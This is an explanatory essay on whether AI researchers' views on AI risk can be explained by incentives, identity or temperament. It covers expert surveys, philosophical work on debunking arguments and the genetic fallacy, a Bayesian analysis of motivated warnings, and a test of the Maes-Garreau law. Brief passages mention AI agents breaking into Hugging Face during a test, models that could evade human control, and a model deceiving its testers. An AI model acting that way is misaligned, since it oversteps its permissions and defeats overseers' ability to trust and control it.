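# Explaining AI researchers' views on AI risk by psychology, incentives or temperament

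## What AI researchers disagree about, and how the disagreement is explained

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about AI risk, the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe for humanity, up to extinction or permanent loss of control. Concerned researchers think the chance is large enough to demand action now. Skeptical researchers think it is very small or remote, or that the question is badly posed. AI optimists expect advanced AI to go well. They overlap only partly with the skeptics, since an optimist may expect very powerful AI within a few years and many skeptics do not.

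These researchers all know roughly the same technical facts, so observers have often explained the disagreement by the researchers' pay, self-image, personality or social circle. These observers attribute alarm to marketing or nerves, and calm to greed or denial.

### The spread of views

Both camps include eminent researchers. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that it was not unreasonable to put the risk of human extinction through AI over the next ten years at 10%, though he added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Bengio told Canada's House of Commons in March 2026 that it is unacceptable to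 deploy models that could evade human control, and that such models are "on the horizon".

When the Wall Street Journal asked LeCun in October 2024 whether AI would soon threaten humanity, he answered that the idea was "complete B.S." Current language models, in his view, lack lasting memory, reasoning, planning and a grasp of the physical world. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, wrote in 2023 in his newsletter The Batch that the arguments for extinction are vague and come down to "it could happen". He could no more disprove them, he wrote, than he could disprove that Earth's radio signals will bring hostile aliens. (The skeptics' statements are two to three years older than the others, so this is a rough comparison.)

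*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects individual estimates of the probability of catastrophe, nicknamed p(doom), which range from effectively zero to computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9%. These numbers are less comparable than they look, because people mean different events and time spans. Hinton's 10% refers to everyone dying within ten years. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated risks over three rounds in late 2025. The study counted an outcome such as a million deaths or a $100 billion loss as catastrophic, a much lower threshold than Hinton's. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing such an outcome within five years. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* presented "a 10 per cent chance" from this study alongside Hinton's figure as if both measured the same thing.

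The best evidence on ordinary researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed the field four times since 2016. It published the fourth round in September 2026, but researchers answered in December 2024, about 19 months before OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the group removed those it had invited by mistake.

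The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, up from 5% and 16.2% in the 2023 round. Across three variants of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. The political writer Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reports the quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%. So about a quarter of these researchers put the chance at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more, although they all publish at the same few venues.

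The wording of the survey questions clearly matters a great deal. Respondents gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large. Some researchers reject the questions altogether. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined to take part in the 2023 round because he thought many questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it, because the questions did not specify how extinction would happen. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, thinks it is important to know whether most researchers share the worry, and in AI Impacts' *FAQ* she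 argues that critics underrate how robust the method is.

The effect of the low response rate is easier to estimate. A commenter in the forum discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suggested that concerned researchers might be three times as likely to answer as the rest. If the true share of concerned researchers is *p*, the survey would then show 3*p*/(1 + 2*p*), so the 51% who gave at least a 10% chance in the 2024 round would correspond to a true share of about 26%. Even after this large revision, a quarter of the field would still be at a level that LeCun calls nonsense, so it seems fairly safe to conclude that researchers' estimates vary widely, even if the exact median is uncertain. Arithmetic can't correct other gaps in the sample, which probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies because they publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts draws on.

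Part of the spread in researchers' estimates may come from uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collected experts' forecasts about AI progress and found that roughly half of the total variation came from individuals' uncertainty about their own answers and half from differences between individuals. Two researchers who are equally unsure can give very different single estimates without disagreeing about much.

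### Belief, statement and work

What a researcher believes, says and works on may not match, and many explanations fail to distinguish them. Surveys measure belief reasonably well, since each answer is averaged with others and respondents risk little by giving it. Speaking publicly is riskier. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a one-sentence warning that many AI leaders signed in 2023, came with the explanation that it "can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of training models there and at OpenAI, made the stronger claim that executives choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press and admit to fear in private. Outsiders cannot check this, but if he is right, public statements understate belief. Ng, by contrast, has argued in a letter that some of the warnings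 serve the people who give them.

Some researchers who work for companies that build AI also warn about its risks. Evan Hubinger, whose job at Anthropic is to keep AI systems in line with human values, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gives at least 10%, a figure he calls "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Nanda told Palisade Research, a nonprofit that filmed interviews with current and former lab staff, that he would leave if he did not believe his work reduced the risk. In the same series, Jeffrey Ladish said he had left Anthropic because AI development needs real government oversight, as SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje,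 tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports. People who warn about AI also sometimes publish with people who build it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists Hinton and Bengio as co-authors alongside Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

A salary might stop someone from voicing a belief without changing it, or keep someone in a job they think is dangerous. Explaining either case doesn't explain why anyone *believes* the risk is high or low.

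Knowing what a researcher believes about AI risk still leaves open what pace of development they prefer and what worries them most. When AI Impacts asked which global pace of development would make respondents most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one, as Portfolio reports. In the same survey, 72% wanted more research on AI safety. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. That is compatible with the AI Impacts result, because someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry mostly about other things.

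### Four kinds of explanation

An incentive explanation attributes a stated view to what the speaker gains by stating it, such as money, attention, funding or favorable law. Critics of the 2023 AI Impacts survey offered one when they pointed out that some of the group's funding came from backers of effective altruism. That movement tries to do the most good with limited resources and treats AI as a leading threat. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments.

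Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, often hears that people concerned about AI risk want publicity or nonprofit money, and that skeptics want to get rich by controlling powerful AI. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) calls these explanations "too glib". He writes that many concerned people have given up fortunes to do merely well-paid safety work, and that skeptics have a far stronger interest in staying alive than in getting rich. His first point seems stronger, because a desire for money does not easily explain why someone would voice a worry that loses them money. His second point works only if skeptics already see a danger, and people who say that money blinds the skeptics are claiming that they don't see it.

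Identity explanations attribute a view to the speaker's self-image or group membership. According to *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı* in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Akit, for example, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said that the people at the top of the labs see themselves as the good side and believe things would turn out worse if they stopped. Bengio has since given an identity explanation for his own earlier lack of concern.

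Temperament explanations trace a researcher's view of AI risk to lasting personality traits. Someone might say, for example, that one researcher fears AI because she has always been anxious, or that another dismisses the risk because he has always been cheerful.

A content explanation attributes a person's view to the arguments and evidence they accept. Nielsen prefers this kind. He thinks the disagreement comes mainly from "sincerely held differences in underlying assumptions". One such assumption is about whether there is a cheap, easily built technology that could end humanity and that a clever enough machine could find. Another is about whether institutions would respond in time if there is, as they mostly have with earlier inventions. A question whose answer would change a person's view is called a crux. A content explanation doesn't imply that the view is well founded, because people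 can accept bad arguments.

The four kinds can also work together. An anxious student may read more about disasters and so find better arguments for expecting them. A lab employee may weigh evidence in a way that favors the conclusion he wants, usually without noticing, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. An incentive or identity then affects what he actually believes, through how he weighs the arguments. Whether such a cause counts against the belief is a separate question of logic.

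Selection effects can produce the same patterns without changing anyone's mind. They arise when people with a certain view or trait join or leave a group, so that the group appears to have shaped them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a Harvard event on the subject, the audience gave a mean probability of 50.5% to extinction or severe disempowerment. Researchers had given a median of 5% in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, from which the question was adapted. The paper attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend, and partly to differences in wording and population and to changes in AI over two years. Palisade acknowledges the same weakness in its interviews, because it approached people through its own contacts and members of safety teams are over-represented. If AI safety groups mostly hire people who already worry about AI risk, a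 comparison of employers will show a strong link between job and belief even if no job changed anyone's belief.

### Two early examples

People have explained opinions about AI by the psychology of those who hold them for about as long as the field has existed. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing considered nine objections to the idea that machines could think. One, which he called the "heads in the sand" objection, was that the consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that there can be none. Turing traced it to a wish to think of humans as superior to the rest of creation and safe in their commanding position. He expected this feeling to be strong in intellectual people, who value the power of thinking more than others do, but he did not test that prediction. He thought the objection too slight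 to need refuting and suggested that "consolation would be more appropriate". He answered most of the other objections with arguments, so he used psychology alongside reasoning rather than as a substitute for it.

James Lighthill also used psychology to explain AI's enthusiasts. Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician, surveyed AI for the council that funded British university science, and his report appeared in 1973. He divided the field into advanced automation, computer studies of the nervous system, and a bridge between the two, which he identified with building robots. He saw little justification for the robot work and, to explain why people did it, mentioned the theory that men throw themselves into creative work to compensate for being unable to bear children. Building robots, he remarked, would be the ideal compensation. He called the hypothesis highly uncertain, but cited as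 evidence that the robots of the day lived in something like a child's world, where they played games, did puzzles and built towers of bricks. The limits of 1973 computers explain this equally well, since toy problems were the only ones they could handle.

John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, published a reply in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1974. He objected that Lighthill's three categories left out the field's main scientific activity, the study of information and problem solving in their own right, apart from any application and from how brains solve problems. Lighthill needed a hidden motive, such as the one in his remark about childbirth, only because his categories left out this openly scientific one. McCarthy also had criticisms of AI research, and complained of papers that showed off what a program could do without explaining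 how it worked.

Turing and Lighthill both inferred motives from the outside, which is quick but very hard to check. Other methods take more work. Investigators can ask researchers about their own motives, though few may agree to talk. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 of the 182 people invited. Those who agree may distrust their own testimony, as Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind did when she told Palisade to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her. Investigators can also use personality tests to compare researchers' traits with their stated views. Comparing researchers by employer shows whether views vary with who pays them, and tracking people who change jobs shows whether their views change too. Dated predictions allow a check on whether forecasters tend to place the event they predict within their own lifetimes.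 In a structured debate, organisers bring together people who disagree for weeks and record which arguments, if any, change their minds. Finally, investigators can analyse the arguments themselves to see whether someone who accepted the premises would reach the same view regardless of salary or temperament.

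## When the cause of a belief counts against it

Suppose an investigator tracks AI researchers through several changes of job and finds that their views on AI risk shift to match their financial interests. Those views could still be correct, whether they come from a researcher who owns shares in an AI company and thinks the danger is small or from one who earns a living by warning that it is large. Still, it would be odd to learn about these interests and trust the researchers exactly as much as before. Philosophers have studied when such a discovery should change someone's mind. Most of their examples are not about AI, but their answers apply to it fairly well.

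### The genetic fallacy and Bulverism

A person commits the genetic fallacy by judging a claim true or false from its origin, without considering the reasons for it. ("Genetic" here means "relating to origin".) The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring shape of the benzene molecule while daydreaming about a snake biting its own tail. A daydream is a poor source for chemistry, but chemists accept the ring because of experiments. Both sides commit the fallacy in arguments about AI. "The labs talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, so there is no danger" and "he owns AI stock, so his reassurances must be false" both reject a claim because the speaker stands to gain from it, without considering the reasons for it.

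In the early 1940s C. S. Lewis, the British novelist and literary scholar, named a common version of this Bulverism, after its imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. At five, Bulver hears his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies, "Oh you say that because you are a man." The boy concludes that he doesn't need to refute his opponents. He can assume they are wrong and explain how they came to be wrong.

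Lewis also gave a more ordinary example, in which he does his accounts, concludes that he has a large bank balance, and somebody wonders whether this is wishful thinking. Studying his state of mind won't settle the question, so he tells the doubter to "sit down and work through the sum yourself" (reprinted in Futility Closet, 2023). His psychology is irrelevant if the sum is right, but may help explain the mistake if it is wrong. So Lewis allowed psychological explanations of error, but only once someone had found the error by other means. He also noticed that each side can dismiss the other's reasoning as psychologically motivated, until nobody trusts reasoning at all.

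The example suits Lewis's case well, because anyone can check a bank balance in a few minutes. Nobody can check AI risk that way, because the arguments depend on forecasts about machines that don't exist yet and about how governments and companies will behave when they do. Most people can't check even the technical parts, so they rely to some extent on what researchers tell them. And Lewis seems to go too far even about the bank balance. If the doubter learned that he had done his accounts drunk, she would be right to trust the total less until she had checked it, though only checking the sum could settle whether it was correct.

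The opposite mistake is to conclude that a view is false because someone used the genetic fallacy to argue for it. Someone who dismisses AI risk only because AI companies talk about it has reasoned badly, but AI might still be harmless.

### Debunking arguments

The drunk accountant is a simple case of what philosophers call a debunking argument. The debunker claims that a belief loses support because its cause has no connection with its truth. He doesn't have to claim that the belief is false. The best-known version is about morality. If natural selection gave people their moral beliefs because those beliefs helped their ancestors survive and have children, people would probably hold them whether or not they were true. Sharon Street and Richard Joyce both defended arguments of this kind in 2006.

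Many causes of belief are also good reasons, though, and a debunker needs a cause that isn't. Roger White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, starts with his belief that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy. He believes it because he remembers that the child's name is Owen, and that memory is a good reason for the belief. Similarly, a researcher might say that she became worried after seeing a model deceive its testers. Pointing out this cause does nothing to debunk her worry, because what she saw is also a reason for it.

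Katia Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, defines an irrelevant influence on a belief as a factor that has influenced the belief but doesn't bear on whether it is true. The same factor can be irrelevant to one belief and relevant to another. A researcher's job at an AI company comes with a salary, which has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. It may also come with access to unreleased models, which bears directly on what those models can do. So her job can be a reason to trust her less on the first question and more on the second.

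Vavova's main example comes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation mostly accepted a distinction between statements true by definition and statements whose truth depends on facts. Those trained at Harvard mostly rejected it, though both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen concluded that in some sense he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford. This disturbed him, since going to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

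One response, roughly the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's, is that Cohen needn't worry. Either he has good reasons for his view or he doesn't, and if he does, he was lucky that Oxford taught him the right answer. Vavova thinks this can't be right, because it would let people ignore even the strongest evidence that they have made a mistake. A person who learns that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine should start to doubt it, even though the hypnosis has no bearing on where the capital is.

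She makes the point more carefully with an imaginary experiment. Volunteers watch a short video and then read data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients. One volunteer finds the data overwhelming and buys her grandmother a puppy. Then the experimenters write to say that half the volunteers were shown hidden cues in the video that made them read the data as favorable. They won't say which half she was in. She can't conclude that she was in the other half because she can see that pet therapy works, since that would rely on the judgment now in doubt. But the experimenter has no such reason to worry. It's possible that hidden cues are influencing her too, but the volunteer has learned that the chance in her own case is about 50%.

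Vavova concludes from this that people should revise their confidence in a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. An independent reason is one that doesn't rest on the disputed belief or the arguments for it. She gives no formula for how much to revise, because that depends on how bad the influence is and how likely it is to have had an effect. Whether confidence should rise, fall or stay the same also depends on the details. The volunteer should become less sure that pets help, but she has learned nothing to suggest that they don't.

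White thinks irrelevant influences matter only because they draw attention to something else, mainly disagreement. As Vavova reports his argument, the real source of Cohen's trouble is that intelligent people with the same evidence reached the opposite view. White also considers a version of the case in which Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen has good reason to think that they would reject the distinction if it had any. White agrees that Cohen should still worry, but only because this too is a kind of disagreement. Vavova replies that people could find out that a dictator had brainwashed all of them. They would then have good reason to doubt their beliefs even though nobody disagreed. She treats disagreement and irrelevant influence as two separate signs of error.

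They also differ on how much people have to prove. White suspects that worries like Cohen's rest on a rule that people must revise their confidence unless they have independent reason to think they are reliable. Nobody could satisfy that rule for everything they believe, since at some point they have to use their own reasoning to check their own reasoning. White concludes that it must sometimes be legitimate to "endorse our own reasoning from within". Vavova's weaker principle requires people to revise only if they have independent evidence *of error*, so the volunteer has to revise her belief and the experimenter doesn't.

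The dispute over disagreement matters little for AI risk, because researchers do disagree. The dispute over proof matters more, and Vavova's position seems better because it separates challenges backed by evidence from those that only raise a possibility. Telling a skeptic that his salary *might* be distorting his judgment is like telling the experimenter that hidden cues might be influencing her. To put the skeptic in the volunteer's position, a critic would need evidence that salaries do distort researchers' views, and some idea of how much.

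A difference between employers isn't enough to give an independent reason to think one side is wrong. Cohen chose Oxford more or less on a whim, because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts, so the split between the two schools suggests that the schools changed what students thought. But AI researchers often choose an employer because of what they already think. Even Cohen could have kept his confidence if he had known, say, that Harvard's star professor was far more charismatic than anyone at Oxford and that Harvard students tended to follow him blindly. He would then have had an independent reason to think Harvard was wrong.

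Some philosophers think that people with the same evidence can rationally reach different conclusions, for instance because one cares most about a theory's explanatory power and another about its simplicity. This might apply to AI risk, where the evidence is thin and some people trust trends while others trust detailed arguments. Vavova answers that the problem remains, since a salary or a fear could still lead a researcher to break his own standards. He might demand strong evidence for catastrophe and accept weak evidence for safety. In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Seyed Mohammad Yarandi (2023) argues that an irrelevant influence can matter even when it doesn't defeat a belief. In what Yarandi calls gray cases, the influence gives a person reason to act on the worry without giving up the belief. A researcher in that position might ask a colleague with a different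 employer to check his reasoning.

### How much a motive weakens a warning

White and Vavova mostly discuss what people should do about their own beliefs. The public has to decide how far to trust an expert who has something to gain, which is a slightly different problem. Simple arithmetic helps with it, though the numbers below are only illustrative and nobody has measured them.

Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 0.2 probability that AI risk is serious. An expert then warns that it is. How much this should move the listener depends on two things: how likely the expert was to warn if the risk is serious, and how likely she was to warn if it isn't. Call these probabilities *a* and *b*. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, the new probability is

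0.2*a* / (0.2*a* + 0.8*b*)

If the risk is serious in 200 of 1,000 possible situations, a neutral expert who warns with probability 0.8 in those situations and 0.2 in the other 800 gives 160 correct warnings and 160 false alarms. Her warning therefore raises the probability that the risk is serious from 0.2 to 0.5. An expert who gains by warning might warn with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6 instead. He would give 180 correct warnings and 480 false alarms, so his warning raises the probability only to about 0.27.

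| Expert (illustrative) | Warns if risk is serious | Warns if it is not | Probability after a warning | Probability if the expert doesn't warn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Gains by warning | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Warns whatever the truth | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | (always warns) |
| Loses by warning | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.14 |

If an expert would warn whether the risk is large or small, the warning leaves the listener's probability at 0.2, where it started. A known motive can therefore make a warning worthless as evidence, but it doesn't turn the warning into evidence of safety. A warning would push the probability below 0.2 only if the expert were more likely to warn when the risk is small than when it is large, and a desire for money or attention doesn't normally have that effect. "They only say it to sell their product" is at most a reason to ignore what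 they say, and people who conclude from it that the risk is small need some other argument.

A warning from the expert who loses by warning raises the listener's probability the most, from 0.2 to about 0.67. She rarely warns, but she almost never does so without cause, which is why a statement against interest carries so much weight. The last column gives the probability when the expert doesn't warn. If she loses by warning, it falls only to 0.14, because she would probably have kept quiet anyway. If she is neutral, it falls to 0.06. Someone who hears no alarm from people whose jobs depend on AI therefore shouldn't be very reassured.

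Weak testimony can add up. Four warnings from experts who benefit from warning would raise the probability from 0.2 to about 0.56, slightly more than a single warning from a neutral expert would. But this holds only if the four reached their views independently. If they all repeat what their employer's press office told them, their warnings count as roughly one.

In real cases, it is hard to know which row an expert belongs in. Observers disagree about whether a lab executive who talks about extinction is helping his company by making its product sound powerful or harming it by inviting regulation. A listener who mistakes an expert who loses by warning for one who gains would end up at 0.27 instead of 0.67. Guessing at motives is therefore risky, as Andrew Ng has warned while offering his own account of why people warn about AI.

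All of this concerns testimony, where the listener takes the expert's word. If the expert also gives an argument that others can check, her motive doesn't affect whether the argument works. Suppose a company publishes an experiment showing that its training method removes a dangerous behavior, along with everything needed to repeat it. An outsider who repeats it and gets the same result no longer needs to trust the company about that result, just as the doubter no longer needs to trust Lewis once she has done the sum. But a motive can still affect which arguments people get to see, even when each of those arguments is sound. The company might have run ten experiments and published only the three that came out well, and checking those three won't reveal the other seven.

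### The symmetry principle

David Bloor, a sociologist of science at the University of Edinburgh, noticed that historians looked for social or psychological causes of scientists' false beliefs, but tended to explain their true beliefs only by saying that they had followed the evidence. In *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), he argued that this was unscientific. His symmetry principle holds that the same kinds of cause should explain true and false beliefs. It implies that historians ought to look for the causes of true beliefs too, not that all beliefs are equally good.

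Larry Laudan, an American philosopher of science, objected in 1981 that nobody can know in advance that the same kinds of cause lie behind every belief. Someone who has tested a claim carefully may have come to believe it by a very different process from someone who repeats what his friends say. If so, a good explanation should treat them differently, and historians have to find out case by case how people came to their beliefs.

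Laudan seems right about this, but the principle keeps most of its practical value. Nobody yet knows how dangerous advanced AI is, so anyone who starts by asking "why do they refuse to see the danger?" or "why do they panic over nothing?" has assumed an answer to the question in dispute, just as young Bulver did. It is safer to start by asking the same questions about both sides and allow the answers to differ. Money might make lab employees calm, but it might also make people alarmed when they work for nonprofits whose donors worry about AI. Similarly, if anxiety might lead to alarm, a sunny disposition might lead to calm. Lighthill didn't consider both sides in this way. He mentioned a hidden motive for people who built robots, but none for people who, like him, doubted that robots were worth building.

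### Four tests for an explanation

A psychological explanation of someone's view is a claim about the world, and evidence can count for or against it like any other claim. Four questions do most of the work:

1. Does the trait or incentive vary with the view?
2. Does the view change when the incentive does?
3. Does the account predict something not already known?
4. Does it explain more than the stated arguments do?

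The easiest thing to check is whether the trait varies with the view, but observers often skip this, usually because they look at only one side. Finding that many concerned researchers are anxious means little until someone has given the same questionnaire to skeptics, who may be just as anxious. Similarly, owning shares in AI companies can't explain why some employees are calm if the employees who warn about risk own just as many. A few exceptions don't refute a tendency, however. Hubinger and Nanda both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more while working for AI companies, but such jobs could still make most people calmer.

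Even a strong link between a belief and a person's traits or job may reflect reverse causation, in which the belief leads to the traits or job. A cheerful student might find the arguments about AI risk convincing and take a job at an AI safety organization because she is worried. After a year of thinking about catastrophe every day, she is anxious and sleeps badly. A psychologist who surveys the organization and finds anxious people who give high estimates of the risk might conclude that anxiety, or working there, makes people believe in AI risk. Both conclusions would be wrong in her case, because her worry about AI led to both the job and the anxiety. Likewise, someone may accept a high salary at an AI lab because they already think the risk is tiny. To separate these possibilities, an investigator would need to measure people's traits and views before they take the job, ideally before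 they hear the arguments, and again later.

Checking whether a researcher's view changes with the incentive is a better test of the cause, but only if it's clear which changed first. Jacob Coxon's public warnings after he left Anthropic fit an incentive explanation, since he no longer had a job there to protect. They fit a content explanation equally well, since he may have left because he was already alarmed. The most useful cases are those where the incentive changes for reasons unrelated to anyone's opinion of AI risk, such as an acquisition or a collapse in the company's share price. Investigators would also have to ask employees in private, or they would learn only what people feel free to say. This test works less well for temperament explanations, because lasting traits by definition don't change much.

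Predictions matter because a motive is easy to find after the fact. Turing's remark that intellectual people would feel most strongly about human superiority was a real prediction, although he never checked it. Some accounts can't make any predictions, because they would fit whatever happened. The philosopher Karl Popper made this complaint about the psychology of Alfred Adler, who traced much of human behavior to feelings of inferiority. Popper imagined a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save it. Adler's theory could explain both by saying that the first man needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue.

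An explanation of someone's views on AI can be uninformative in the same way as a warning from an expert who would warn whatever the truth. Someone might explain a lab chief executive's warnings about AI as advertising its power, his assurances that it is safe as an attempt to calm regulators, and his silence as following his lawyers' advice. Any one of these explanations might be true of a particular person, but together they don't explain why he did one thing and not another. An observation supports an explanation only if it is more likely under that explanation than under the alternatives, so an explanation that fits every outcome equally well isn't supported by any of them.

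The last question is whether the account explains anything that the researchers' own arguments don't. In another made-up example, 30% of researchers at AI companies are concerned about AI risk, compared with 50% at universities. Pay could explain this gap, but so could researchers' views on whether governments and companies would respond in time if AI became dangerous. Suppose 20% of company researchers doubt that they would, compared with 60% of university researchers. In both groups, 70% of those who doubt it are concerned, compared with 20% of those who expect a timely response. These differences in expectations account for the whole gap, so once we know whether a researcher expects a timely response, knowing where they work doesn't help predict whether they are concerned.

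This result would favor a content explanation without proving it. The salary might have made company researchers more trusting of institutions, which would be motivated reasoning at an earlier step. Or people who distrust institutions might avoid working for AI companies. To find out which, an investigator would have to ask researchers the question about institutions before they accepted their jobs and again a few years later.

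## Do researchers predict human-level AI within their own lifetimes?

At least one psychological explanation of AI forecasts, the Maes-Garreau law, has been tested. According to this law, forecasters predict that a great technological change will come just before they expect to die, which suggests that they hope it will save them. The law is about when advanced AI will arrive, not how dangerous it is, but timing affects concern about risk because someone who expects human-level AI in 20 years has more reason to worry about it now than someone who expects it in 200.

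### What the law predicts

Kevin Kelly, an editor of Wired magazine, named the law in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007). He took the idea from Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, who noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers. They expected this to become possible soon after the "singularity", the moment when machines overtake human intelligence. In a 1993 talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea", Maes compared the years people had publicly predicted for such copying with the years they would turn 70. Her colleague Rodney Brooks later wrote that the years matched in every case. Maes suspected that women feel less desire to escape death this way because they can bear children, which is close to the theory about robot builders that Lighthill had mentioned twenty years earlier.

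Maes didn't write up the talk or keep the data, so Kelly collected predictions of the singularity himself. About half of the predicted dates fell within the forecaster's lifetime, assuming he lived to 100. The journalist Joel Garreau had noticed the same hope about other technologies, and Kelly named the law after both. In his wording, most favorable predictions about future technology fall within the Maes-Garreau Point, the latest date a prediction can come true within the lifetime of the person who made it.

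Kelly's version is much looser than what Maes reported. A 25-year-old who expects human-level AI in 15 years satisfies it, but she would be only 40 by then, so nobody would suspect that her forecast came from hoping AI would save her from death. In Maes's stricter version, the predicted date falls close to the end of the forecaster's life. If people live to 80, a 30-year-old should predict AI in about 50 years and a 60-year-old in about 20. If age makes no difference, both age groups should predict about the same number of years on average.

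Averages can make the law look true when it isn't. If everyone says "20 years" whatever their age, a group of 55-year-olds will predict AI when they are 75, near the end of their expected lives. Maes's colleagues may have been of similar ages, so a proper test needs both young and old forecasters. Even a strong cluster of dates near death wouldn't prove that forecasters hoped to be saved. Kelly also suggested that people find it hard to imagine the world after their own death, and so picture the future within their lifetimes.

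### The test on 95 predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI dating back to the 1950s. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned about advanced AI, had paid for the database. Ninety-five of the predictions gave some kind of date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, for instance by taking the middle of a range, and had to guess what people meant by phrases like "within thirty years".

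Kaj Sotala did the first count, using the 65 of the 95 predictions for which he knew the forecaster's age or it was obvious that the forecaster would be dead by the predicted date. Assuming that everyone lives to 80, 31 of these predictions fell within the forecaster's lifetime and 34 fell after it. Some people had made several predictions, so he also counted only the earliest one from each person. Of those 46 people, 19 expected to see human-level AI and 27 didn't. So even Kelly's loose version, which requires most predictions to fall within the forecaster's lifetime, failed.

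The strict version of the law did worse. Sotala compared the predicted date with the person's expected death for 37 people, and only 6 of the dates were within five years of it. The full set ranged from 41 years before death to 184 years after. In the published paper, which used 55 predictions, 12 (22%) were within five years. Armstrong and Sotala didn't calculate how many would be that close by chance, but some would, so even the 22% isn't clear evidence for the law.

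Kelly's version also depends heavily on the assumed lifespan. In Sotala's list, 18 of the 37 people expected AI by the time they died, but if they all lived to 100, as Kelly assumed, the number would be about 27. The strict version is harder to defend by assuming a different lifespan, because a real cluster of predictions would still be visible around some other age.

AI Impacts later tested the law differently, by correlating forecasters' ages with their predicted time to AI. Its researchers edited the database, removing duplicates, survey summaries and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and adding some missing predictions. This left 65 predictions, coincidentally the same number as in Sotala's count. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives the correlation as -0.017. If everyone followed the strict law, it would be -1, since each extra year of age would take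 one year off the prediction. Age therefore accounts for only about 0.03% of the variation in predicted time to AI.

In *The Maes-Garreau Law*, AI Impacts allows that another effect might be hiding a weak correlation. This is possible because a few predictions of AI centuries from now can obscure one. But Sotala's count doesn't have this weakness, and it gave the same result. AI Impacts also points out that human-level AI wouldn't directly save anyone from death, whereas copying a mind might. Maes could therefore have been right about her colleagues, though nobody can check without her data.

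### A mislabeled column

Armstrong and Sotala also attracted attention by reporting that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. If so, AI researchers' knowledge would seem to be no help in predicting AI. But Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala seem to have used a column for how each person had arrived at the prediction, where one possible entry was "expert authority". This entry covered experts who relied on intuition and non-experts who relied on experts. An AI researcher who gave an argument for his date therefore counted as a non-expert. Brooks and four others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

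The table groups people by their actual work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) researchers are those who work directly on building a machine with general abilities. The medians are AI Impacts' figures for predictions made since 2000, and the percentages come from a new analysis that Armstrong contributed to Grace's post.

| Group | Median date for human-level AI | Predicted it 10–25 years ahead | Predicted it more than 75 years ahead |
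|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
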